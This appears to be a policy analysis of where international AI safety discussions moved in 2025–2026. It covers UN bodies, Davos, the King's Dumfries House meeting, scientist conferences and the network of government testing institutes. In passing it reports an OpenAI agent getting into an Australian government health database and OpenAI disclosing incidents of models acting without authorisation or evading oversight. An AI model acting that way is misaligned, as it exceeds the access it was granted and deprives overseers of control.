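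However, the ranking is limited evidence. A group that put safety first may have been thinking of chatbots and children rather than biological weapons, and governments that put capacity first may still have considered safety important. Pakistan's delegate argued that the two belong together, since "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess" and the ability to test AI is concentrated in the countries that build it. Capacity-building could therefore enable more people to check companies' claims, but only if it included testing advanced models, which is expensive and requires access that companies seldom give.

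The UN system is already working on what governments asked for. In the closing session, recorded in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official counted 623 AI capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies. Only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one body.

### Is AI for Good a trade fair?

The ITU's AI for Good summit opened at Palexpo on 7 July, while the Dialogue was still in session, and ran until 10 July. It drew a record number of visitors, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026). The programme covered the security of AI agents and methods for testing models. At the event, a Chinese government research institute called on organisations worldwide to pool their tools for evaluating models. This work is useful because nobody can enforce a common limit until engineers have common tests, but it does not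 commit developers to anything.

AI for Good had already taken up governance a year earlier. Its 2025 edition drew more than ten thousand people and held its own AI Governance Dialogue, according to the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). Anne Bouverot had run the Paris summit five months before. At least one organiser therefore moved from the summits to the UN, but she had dismissed existential risk as science fiction.

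The newest addition is the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members and first met on 8 July. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda launched it with Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the ITU. Its members include heads of state and government from countries such as Estonia, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Singapore. Executives on the commission include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

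This group includes company heads and heads of government, a little like the leaders' session at Bletchley Park. But the ITU modelled it on an earlier commission for spreading broadband, and its declared priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Connecting them is not a bad aim just because the companies would like them as customers, but that aim gives neither side much reason to raise the dangers of the companies' best models.

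The label "trade fair" therefore fits AI for Good, but it isn't much of a criticism. The event was partly an exhibition from the start, and nobody relied on it to restrain frontier developers, so there were no safety talks for commercial activity to displace.

The Dialogue next door is a more useful comparison, because the General Assembly had set its topics and no host country was using it to attract investors. Its conclusions still look much like the New Delhi declaration, with a lot about access and skills and nothing specific about severe risk. This suggests that governments' own priorities did more than exhibitors and deals to take safety off the summits' agenda.

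### The Security Council takes up loss of control

The Security Council has fifteen members and can make decisions that bind every UN member. Any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto those decisions. Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, four months before the Bletchley Park summit, and the United States called the second in December 2024, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. South Korea organised another in September 2025.

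On 23 September 2026, the French foreign minister chaired a UN Security Council meeting on the risks of frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter of international security, and so the Council's business, because it gives more people access to dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

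The United States and China disagreed about what should follow. Michael Kratsios of the White House warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China is open to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Because the United States has a veto, the Security Council's power to bind states is of little use here, and a briefing commits no one to anything.

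This meeting is still the strongest evidence that safety talks moved to the UN. The Council is small, the United States and China both belong to it, and France had explicitly put severe risk on the agenda. The focus on loss of control was also new, so the meeting was not just a continuation of the Council's earlier ones on AI.

But the meeting seems to have had causes other than the summits. The Center on International Cooperation links it to AI agents breaking into government systems and to calls, some from within the industry, to slow down. Its account does not mention the summits. France also had an easy opportunity because it held the presidency of the Council, which passes to a different member each month and lets the holder choose a subject for a special meeting. In June, France had raised frontier AI at the G7, which it also chaired, and in November Macron held his own meeting in Paris.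 France was using whichever forum it was running. That could keep AI safety under discussion for a year, but it does not establish a new forum for the talks, because the next president may choose another subject.

In the General Assembly's general debate that month, 128 of the 194 speakers mentioned AI, while only five had done so four years earlier. Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with climate change and inequality. Such a steep rise in mentions probably has more to do with the technology than with disappointment over any summit.

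### One more session

*AI explained*, from the UN information centre UNRIC, describes the Panel's job as "scientific rather than regulatory". The Dialogue lets governments compare experiences but cannot make rules. The Dialogue also may not last long. The UN describes it as yearly, but the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York.

Governments will review the Global Digital Compact at around the same time, an obvious occasion to extend the Dialogue or let it lapse. By then the UN will have a new secretary-general, since Guterres's term ends in December 2026. Experts at a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought these changes made it unclear how to proceed. One of them thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate what other bodies do, like the conductor of an orchestra.

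On 16 October 2026, the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs of the next session. South Korea hosted the summit that produced the companies' safety commitments, so it may be more inclined than most countries to ask about them. The Panel's first full report is due in time for the session, and the AI summit in Geneva takes place a month after the session.

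### The four tests

| | UN Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue, July 2026 | AI for Good, July 2026 | Security Council, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk on the agenda | Yes, including loss of control | Barely: some speeches, but not in the points of agreement | In part: testing and the security of AI agents | Yes, including loss of control |
| Attendance | 40 experts, including two each from the United States and China | 163 countries and some companies; the United States sent an adviser | Many governments and companies; some heads of state on the new commission | Ministers and ambassadors, including the United States and China |
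| Specific commitments | None, by design | None | None on severe risk | None |
| Checking | Reviews published evidence; cannot inspect companies | None | None | None |

The Security Council comes closest to Bletchley Park on the first two tests, though the AI companies are not members and Bletchley Park also produced a signed declaration. No part of the UN has matched the commitments that companies made in Seoul. The Panel has done the most to follow up on them, by pointing out that companies still set their own thresholds and design their own tests. The Panel cannot summon a company to explain itself, and the governments that received its report in Geneva did not ask for that power.

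## Did it move to Davos and other meetings of company leaders?

At Davos in January 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies promised nothing, but they spoke about losing control of AI far more openly than governments did in their New Delhi declaration a month later. In September, King Charles brought AI executives to a Scottish country house. The principles that followed in December were worded so broadly that it would be hard to show a company had broken them. When several company heads publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, some of their customers sued.

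### What the company heads said in Davos

Shontell (2026) reports in *CEOs at Davos were split* that AI was "top of mind" at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting, though much of the talk was about jobs. The session that dealt most directly with severe risk was "The Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can). The World Economic Forum's *3 messages to young people from leaders at Davos* (2026) lists it as a half-hour session on 20 January. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, interviewed Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

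The two men disagreed about timing. A year earlier, Amodei had predicted that a model would match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027, and he still thought this was not far off. Hassabis kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. The timing depended largely on how soon AI systems could build better AI systems without human help. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, that others in Davos argued about the same question.

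Amodei and Hassabis agreed about the danger. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei worried about keeping control of autonomous systems smarter than any human, individuals who might use AI for bioterrorism, and misuse by authoritarian states. He called the situation "such a crisis" that people should devote almost all their effort to it. Hassabis wanted international agreement on minimum safety standards for releasing models and thought a slightly slower pace would be good for society.

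Minton Beddoes pointed out that they could slow down. Amodei answered that they could not, because adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed and a mutual slowdown would be very hard to enforce. He proposed ending sales of advanced chips to China. That would leave only the competition between himself and Hassabis, which he said he was "very confident that we can work out".

Developers face a collective action problem because each would prefer a slower race but will not slow down alone. A private conversation can usefully show two rivals that they share this preference, but neither man offered to act on it in Davos. Hassabis ended by saying that more time would be better for the world, and Minton Beddoes replied, "Well, you guys could do something about that."

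The warnings still reached a large audience. Transformer wrote in February that company heads' talk of imminent AGI and the chaos that would follow had "grabbed headlines". Yoshua Bengio was also in Davos and gave the Forum's podcast an interview about the dangers. Loss (2026) reviewed the meeting for the Forum in *Where systems are straining, progress is still possible* and named supply chains, cybersecurity and critical minerals as areas where countries could still work together. Cybersecurity overlaps with the risks of frontier AI, but countries had many reasons to cooperate on it before AGI became a concern.

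### The Forum's own work on AI

The Forum's AI Governance Alliance dates from June 2023, so it cannot be a response to later changes to the summits. It grew out of a conference on responsible AI, and its early work built on the Presidio Recommendations, guidelines on ethical use and international cooperation. By mid-2024 it had more than 350 members from over 280 organisations, according to the World Economic Forum's *Shaping the future of artificial intelligence* (2024). IBM and the consultancy Accenture helped to lead it as "knowledge partners", according to the Technical University of Munich. One of its three original workstreams was on safe systems.

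The Forum has since changed the alliance's name to the AI Global Alliance, dropping the word "governance" much as "safety" had been dropped from the summits' names. Its stated aim is now to advance "responsible and impactful AI adoption", partly to transform industries and make countries more competitive. The World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance* page describes seven tracks. One brings developers and chief scientists together to work on technical guardrails for advanced models, and another is for regulators. Most of the rest concern business, including one that recognizes companies for successful uses of AI.

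The alliance's publications follow the same pattern. The timeline in the World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* lists seven reports launched in the first half of 2026. Judging by their titles, they are mainly about adopting AI, reorganising companies around it and investing in national AI capacity. The closest to safety is a guide to deploying AI agents that businesses can trust. It may well prevent accidents, but it is for companies that use AI, while the hardest questions at the summits were for the companies that build it.

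A smaller group at the Forum, the Global Future Council on AGI, does work on those questions. Bengio co-chairs it with Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI safety institute. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* page lists five papers published between October 2025 and July 2026. One covers misaligned and deceptive AI agents and the loss of control over them, and two are about international coordination. The most recent argues that a frontier model's skill at hacking may be the first visible sign of how capable it has become.

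This is serious work on severe risk, and all of it appeared after the Paris summit. But the council is a temporary think tank, and no government or company has to answer its papers' recommendations. Bengio's role also makes it doubtful that the discussion moved to the council from another forum. He still chairs the International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley Park, and co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, and he now makes the same arguments to all three audiences.

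### The King's meeting at Dumfries House

On 17 September 2026, King Charles hosted AI leaders at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, the headquarters of his charity. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs private discussions on international affairs, organised the day. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*, citing Politico, put the guest list at around 30. The guests included Hassabis, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Anthropic was also due to send someone.

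The King gave at least an outline of his own views, though a royal official had said beforehand that he would not. In *The king and AI*, a report for the Associated Press, Chan (2026) quotes him calling AI's development "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure". The King asked whether the world needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". He then asked his guests to consider what fundamental principles should guide AI and how to build international agreement on them.

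They disagreed on the most pressing question, whether the industry should slow down. Five days earlier, Amodei had published an essay urging it to do so, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning about the technology. Huang opposed a coordinated slowdown. Speaking straight after the King, he said each company should hold back its products until they were safe: "We've always done that and we should continue to do that." The day before he spoke, OpenAI had disclosed six incidents of worrying behaviour by its models, some of which had acted without authorisation or evaded oversight. Huang's rule works only if a company notices such behaviour in time and is willing to lose ground to competitors while it fixes the problem.

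Ditchley spent the next eleven weeks on confidential talks with the participants and published ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. In outline, as Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, summarises them, they hold that

- AI is an essential engine of human progress, and must serve people and the environment;
- caution at the frontier is common sense;
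- AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design;
- humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and nobody should hold unaccountable power over the technology;
- people should share the benefits and burdens fairly, with better work and wider access to education.

The text also tells developers to address "potential existential risks" (ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026), which is blunter than anything governments signed in Paris or New Delhi. Nvidia, whose head, Huang, had argued against a slowdown, helped draft the text, which recommends caution at the frontier. The talks may have narrowed the gap between Huang and Amodei, but it seems more likely that the wording is loose enough to suit them both, since Huang had never opposed caution by individual companies.

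The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents the principles as values against which people can judge their choices, not as regulation. It names companies that took part but lists no signatories and gives no deadlines. Hassabis, quoted in The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), liked that the initiative "looks beyond regulation" to questions of values. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, also welcomed it but told engineers that the practical work still had to be done, starting with deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. The King hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation".

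### When agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Competition law is an obstacle for executives who want to do more than agree on principles. In the United States, antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and a deal to improve products more slowly could count as one, though a company may slow down on its own.

Amodei had anticipated the problem. In his essay of 12 September, he asked the US government to help the companies talk to each other, or at least to permit it with "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials would not have to attend the talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis all agreed the same day, though Altman saw no need to wait for a waiver before starting work.

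Six days later, and one day after the Dumfries House meeting, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to hold back progress and so made subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They want to represent all paying US subscribers. They say the coordination began in July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure" that kept any one company from slowing down.

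The plaintiffs say they are also worried about safety. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control the safety rules through private deals. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their position on slowing down is close to Huang's and has the same weakness, because the pressure that the July statement was about makes it very hard for a company to slow down alone.

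The lawsuit may fail. The evidence in the news reports consists of public statements, and a court might not treat three executives endorsing a competitor's essay as an agreement. But the threat of a long case in which lawyers read internal messages could still make executives careful about what they discuss in private. A company lawyer would now want to review a remark like Amodei's in Davos, that he and Hassabis could work out the competition between them, before an executive made it.

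A waiver looked unlikely that September. President Trump had rejected calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who often criticizes the technology industry, said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. Even an American waiver would not protect the companies from competition authorities elsewhere.

The Seoul commitments largely avoided the antitrust problem because each company set its own thresholds and never had to agree on a common speed with the others. A law could impose a common limit without raising that problem, because the companies would be obeying a government instead of making a deal with one another. Company heads meeting in Davos or at Dumfries House can only ask governments for such a law.

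### Can a commercial gathering be a refuge from trade fairs?

It seems odd to leave the summits because they are too commercial and go to Davos, where the host, the World Economic Forum, has large companies as its members. In the AGI session, Amodei went within minutes from Anthropic's revenue, which had grown tenfold in a year to about $10 billion, to whether humanity would survive its "technological adolescence". The Forum also needs the goodwill of the companies it would have to confront.

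Speakers in Davos still talked about catastrophe, despite the focus on business. They did not have to agree a text with a hundred governments, so nobody could weaken what they said. Company heads also gave warnings on stage in New Delhi, but governments left those warnings out of the declaration. If the complaint about the summits is that people can no longer speak about severe risk there, Davos offers a bigger audience for much the same speeches. But Davos is no improvement if the complaint is that the summits no longer produce commitments, because the Forum never had a process for producing them.

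Private meetings are better for preparing agreements that others will make. Before the Bletchley Park summit, Ditchley and the University of California, Berkeley, held a preliminary discussion between leading AI researchers and Chinese participants. Such a meeting lets people try out ideas without committing their governments. The Dumfries House talks could serve the same purpose for Britain's G20 presidency, which begins in January 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who attended the Buckingham Palace reception for the principles, wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester.

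Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey's AI institute, told the Associated Press that a royal invitation has "a certain sort of cachet" and that Britain benefits from not competing with the United States and China for the lead in AI. Those advantages help the hosts attract guests but give them no power over the guests afterwards, and confidentiality makes that worse. Viewers could watch the Davos session online and judge whether Amodei had answered the question, but the public cannot know what Nvidia or OpenAI asked Ditchley to leave out.

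### The four tests

| | Davos, January 2026 | The Forum's council on AGI | Dumfries House and its principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk on the agenda | Barely: named by speakers in a session on AGI | Yes, including loss of control | In part: human control and "potential existential risks" |
| Attendance | Heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the main session | Experts, including the head of Japan's AI safety institute | Senior figures from the main Western developers; British ministers |
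| Specific commitments | None | None; recommendations only | None; ten general principles |
| Checking | None | None | None |

Company heads had more direct access to governments at the G7 lunch in Évian and on the AI for Good Global Commission, but neither produced commitments on severe risk. At Davos and Dumfries House, executives promised less than sixteen companies had signed up to in Seoul.

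All three efforts in the table came after the Paris summit, so safety talks could have moved to them from the summits, but the reasons people gave don't suggest that they did. The King spoke of the pace of AI, and Chan connects the King's meeting to warnings that the technology could escape human control. The Next Web observed that the meeting came as "Britain's formal AI channels falter", which suggests that a private gathering was doing what officials had not. But those channels were Britain's own, and the minister responsible for them was among the guests at Dumfries House.

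## Did it move to smaller meetings of scientists and officials?

Scientists and officials kept working on severe risk in small settings throughout 2025 and 2026. Lawmakers in California, and apparently in China, have used some of the results, but no summit or UN meeting has turned them into a commitment. Most of these settings existed before the Paris summit, so people were continuing earlier work.

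### On the fringe of the summits

Some of the small meetings took place around the summits. In Paris, the hastily arranged hotel sessions that Ó hÉigeartaigh describes for RUSI covered new security threats as well as the companies' safety frameworks. The first International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. Chinese experts also came to Paris to call for cooperation on AI risks, and China used the summit to launch an AI safety association. A year later in New Delhi, the Chinese delegation was smaller and announced less, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, a US think tank.

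The second edition of the report had its own event at the Canadian embassy in New Delhi. Yoshua Bengio got stuck in traffic and addressed the guests over a blurry video link. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* that he had changed his route to avoid missing dinner with the prime minister.

Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, argue that events outside the main programme have become more formal meeting places for people who work on AI ethics and safety. Of their four examples, only the dialogue group AI Safety Connect has safety in its name. Judging by their names, the other three are about public participation, AI governance in general and research in the global South. People sidelined by the main summit do meet at these events, but many of them come for reasons other than severe risk.

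### The case for small meetings

Chatham House sees such meetings as the first step in "splintering to scale", its plan for small meetings to work out ideas that larger gatherings adopt later. Scientists would lead some of the small meetings because their findings are easier to trust across political divides. Countries with a reputation for building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, would champion the results.

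After the Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh had also argued for limiting talks to the most advanced models, because the United States should find talks that don't require broad regulation easier to accept.

Since then, however, the United States has endorsed the broad New Delhi declaration but declined to back the second International AI Safety Report and stayed out of the latest joint test by government AI institutes. One reason may be that a narrow process on frontier models mostly concerns American companies.

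### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, came out on 3 February 2026, less than two weeks before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to its advisory panel. China and India were among the 29, but the United States was not. Bengio (2025) had counted 30 countries in *Second Key Update*, an interim report from the previous November, so the United States may be the one that left. Bengio has said the American government commented on earlier drafts.

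The report narrowed its scope while the summits were widening their agenda. The first edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Scientific Panel. It found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

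Governments can support the report without agreeing to anything in it. Their nominees gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full control of the text. The report contains no policy recommendations and includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government.

India's example shows that a government's support for the International AI Safety Report (2026) can mean little. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in one of the report's forewords that "safety and security remain critical priorities". He also singled out thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises in advance what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. A week after the report came out, the draft New Delhi declaration was circulating without the words "safety" or "risk". The report's team had hoped for more, saying in its press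 release that the findings would inform discussions at the summit.

### Scientists' conferences and dialogues with China

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference at the OECD in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before the AI summit there, according to ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that took part. The second ran from 24 to 26 February 2026, according to DFKI, a German AI research centre. It was also in Paris, although that year's summit had been in New Delhi the week before. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. It calls the conference the most important AI governance meeting of 2026, which is generous because a conference of researchers cannot set rules for anyone.

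Chatham House had recommended the conference as a smaller gathering, free of national prestige, that would include Chinese scientists. It was much smaller than the New Delhi summit but at least five times the size of the one at Bletchley Park. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* describes the main message as an urgent need for international "red lines", things no AI system should be allowed to do. Governments would still have to agree on where the lines are and what happens to a company that crosses one.

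Singapore has done more to bring Western and Chinese scientists together. More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met there on 26 April 2025 to agree on which safety problems most need research, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), published by the country's AI safety institute. A second meeting took place from 17 to 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had a 14-member steering committee that included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, as well as Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

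The participants updated their list of research priorities and added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents (Singapore AISI, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*, 2026). A research agenda is one of the easier things for rival countries to share, because scientists in Beijing and California can both want a reliable way to shut down an AI agent without either government giving anything up. It leaves others to decide the harder question of whether to hold back a model until such a method exists. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments discussed AI themselves when President Xi visited the White House in September 2026.

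These meetings had become scattered. On 6 July 2026, nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities and governments discussed safety research in Seoul, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the organiser, the research group FAR.AI. A common theme was that AI safety needs reliable measurements and enforceable standards. The UN's Global Dialogue opened in Geneva the same day.

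### The network of AI safety institutes

Government institutes that test AI have had their own network since November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

In December 2025, the members changed the name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The officials with the most reason to keep the word "safety" had now dropped it too. Britain became the coordinator; the United States had been chair at the time of the Paris summit. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government's announcement of the change, presents the network's work largely as a way to build public trust so that people will adopt AI.

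The network has published three joint tests:

- In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model on mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages, as Singapore AISI describes.
- In February 2025, members published a test of whether models follow safety rules in ten languages, along with work on cybersecurity. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) is dated 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened.
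- In July 2025, they published a test of AI agents that covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

These exercises were mainly practice in how to test. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the third, in which two models acted as agents in the fraud and leakage tests, two others judged their behaviour, and people then checked the transcripts. The institutes were more interested in problems with the method than in the models' scores. One problem they found was that the automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an agent that looks safe in those languages may have been judged badly. This is useful, but it does not help a government decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

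The joint tests then seem to have stopped. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found that none had been published after July 2025, while AI agents improved greatly, and that the United States did not take part in the third joint test. Members still test models separately or in pairs. For instance, Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents can do routine work without leaking data, according to Singapore AISI.

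The network's output in 2026 was advice. Members met in Seoul in July, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed their first guide to good practice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's new initials, NAAIMES, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and let software grade the answers. It explains, for example, how to get a model to perform at its best, since a careless tester can easily underestimate what a model can do.

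The guide leaves out several kinds of test that matter most for severe risk:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- tests of AI agents;
- studies of whether a model helps people do something they could not do otherwise;
- measurements of how a model tends to behave when it has a choice.

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, says the members may cover these later and that agents are next. Starting with the simplest tests is sensible for new evaluators, but the network includes the governments with the most experience of testing dangerous capabilities. After twenty months, it had published shared guidance only on the easier part of testing.

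One reason for moving to smaller meetings may be secrecy. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published before the New Delhi summit, reports that members agreed others should be able to repeat a test but had not agreed on how much detail to share. A full account of how a tester got a model to help with a weapon would also help someone trying to build one. Canada's institute later proposed that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold such details.

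### Has a larger forum adopted any of this?

Chatham House's plan depends on the second step, in which a larger forum takes up what a small one has worked out. The best evidence on this step comes from another small meeting, a closed discussion among AI policy experts on 23 July 2026, which Tanner and colleagues summarise without naming the speakers. The experts discussed California's SB 53, whose rules on reporting incidents draw partly on the International AI Safety Report. The law dates from 2025, so it must have drawn on the report's first edition, which summit delegates discussed in a back room.

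Participants also noticed that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. China nominated someone to the report's panel, but the resemblance doesn't prove that Chinese officials took the categories from the report. If they did, lawmakers in both leading AI countries have borrowed from it, even though the US government declined to back the second edition.

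AI safety talks can also move to technical standards committees. Some participants counted the approval of the first AI standard from a joint committee of European standards bodies among the summer's successes, because such standards support the EU's AI Act. The committee's advantage over a scientific conference is that companies can use its standards to show that they comply with a law.

International forums have taken up much less. The G7's digital ministers have said they want to build on the network of institutes, but they have not given it a new task. The UN Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report both use the term "evidence dilemma", which is unsurprising because Bengio helps to lead both. Governments in New Delhi had the report but did not mention frontier AI in their declaration.

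Small groups can therefore produce work that others use, as Chatham House expected, but so far the users have mostly been domestic lawmakers. A legislature can turn a list of risks into a duty for companies without a summit or the agreement of a hundred other governments, as California's did.

### Three objections to small meetings

Experts have no authority, but they can have influence if someone with power listens to them, as happened with SB 53. They also need information. People at the July discussion complained that outsiders can see little of how AI companies control risks internally, beyond what the companies publish. They suggested deciding what information companies should make public and what they should share only with official bodies and evaluators. A conference can recommend such a rule but cannot make a company follow it. The government institutes are better placed to get this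 information because some have testing agreements with companies, but those agreements are with individual governments, not the network.

Small meetings can also repeat existing inequalities, as Chatham House itself warned. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each of the three joint tests also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, began by labelling and analysing models' answers in Kiswahili. By the third test it was designing tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and its staff were credited as co-authors. But there is no record of Kenya running a model, and others had designed the scoring. The network also tested models in Hindi and Telugu, although it had no Indian member.

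Money is only part of the explanation. The documents also have no record of Canada running a model in these tests, and they do not show whether either country wanted to. An institute that has only supplied questions may be unable to repeat the test when the next model comes out.

Other small settings are more open. The advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report has nominees from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. IASEAI's first conference was free and by invitation only, but people could apply for a place, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*. The inequality is greatest in work that requires computing power and access to models, which also produces the most important evidence about severe risk.

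The last objection is that experts may lose their audience if leaders stop holding summits on safety. The International AI Safety Report is most at risk because leaders at Bletchley Park commissioned it, governments nominate its panel, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of its secretariat. The network depends less on summits, since its members now meet alongside machine learning conferences, and the IASEAI conference grew in the year it stopped sharing a city with the summit. Having leaders nearby did not help the report much in New Delhi. Their presence might help more after an accident, when they would want to know what the experts had been saying.

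### The four tests

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Network of institutes | IASEAI conference, 2026 | Singapore meeting, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk on the agenda | Yes, as the main subject | In part: cybersecurity, but the 2026 guide omits most of the relevant tests | In part: calls for red lines | Yes, as a subject for research |
| Attendance | Over 100 experts; nominees from 29 countries, including China but not the United States | Ten governments' institutes, including the United States but not China | Over 800 researchers from 65 countries | Western and Chinese scientists, with some companies and officials |
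| Specific commitments | None, by design | None; advice for evaluators | None | None; research priorities |
| Checking | Reviews the evidence; cannot inspect companies | Members can test models, but the joint tests were mainly about methods | None | None |

Each of these settings includes only some of the people and governments that met at Bletchley Park. Chinese and Western scientists meet in Singapore, but without the ministers or company heads who could act on their advice. The network includes the American government but not the Chinese one. This is consistent with the talks having scattered. The second step that Chatham House hoped for has hardly begun internationally.

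It is harder to show that the trade fairs caused the scattering. The International AI Safety Report and the network both began before the Paris summit, and the first IASEAI conference took place just days before it. The first Singapore meeting came two months after Paris, but IMDA, the Singaporean government agency that hosts the meetings, gives other reasons for them. Its *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026) cites the need for safety research to keep pace with commercial progress in AI. The sessions in Paris hotels are the clearest case of people moving a safety discussion because a summit had no room for it.

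## Are the decisions now made in Washington and Beijing?

In June 2026 a letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide. No summit, G7 meeting or UN body has done anything comparable. The episode supports the view that the two states whose companies build frontier AI now make the decisions on AI safety, a rival to the prediction that safety talks will move to other forums. Washington made many decisions in 2026, though companies are free to ignore most of them. Beijing's main international project, a new AI organisation, is mostly about cooperation on innovation.

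### Why two governments might be enough

Around the time of the New Delhi summit, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *What AI Summits Are For* that America and China will govern AI for the foreseeable future, whatever the rest of the world does. One reason is that AI now affects so much of politics that no specialised forum can contain it. Leicht suggests that the Munich Security Conference, or even the Republican National Convention, is as much an AI summit as the official one. The other reason is that both powers understand how much AI matters to them and will resist outside attempts to control its pace. Other countries have little to threaten or bargain with, so "there isn't any forcing function" for a global conversation, as Leicht told Perrigo.

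The distribution of computing power supports this. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN Scientific Panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10% or so.

*The Delhi Gap*, which Leicht wrote after the summit, describes it as two events, a trade show attended by hundreds of thousands of people and a serious meeting about frontier AI in which "almost no one but the AI companies and the U.S. delegation" took part. On this account, most governments stayed away from the serious conversation because they did not believe that progress at the frontier would matter much to them, not because the trade fair crowded it out.

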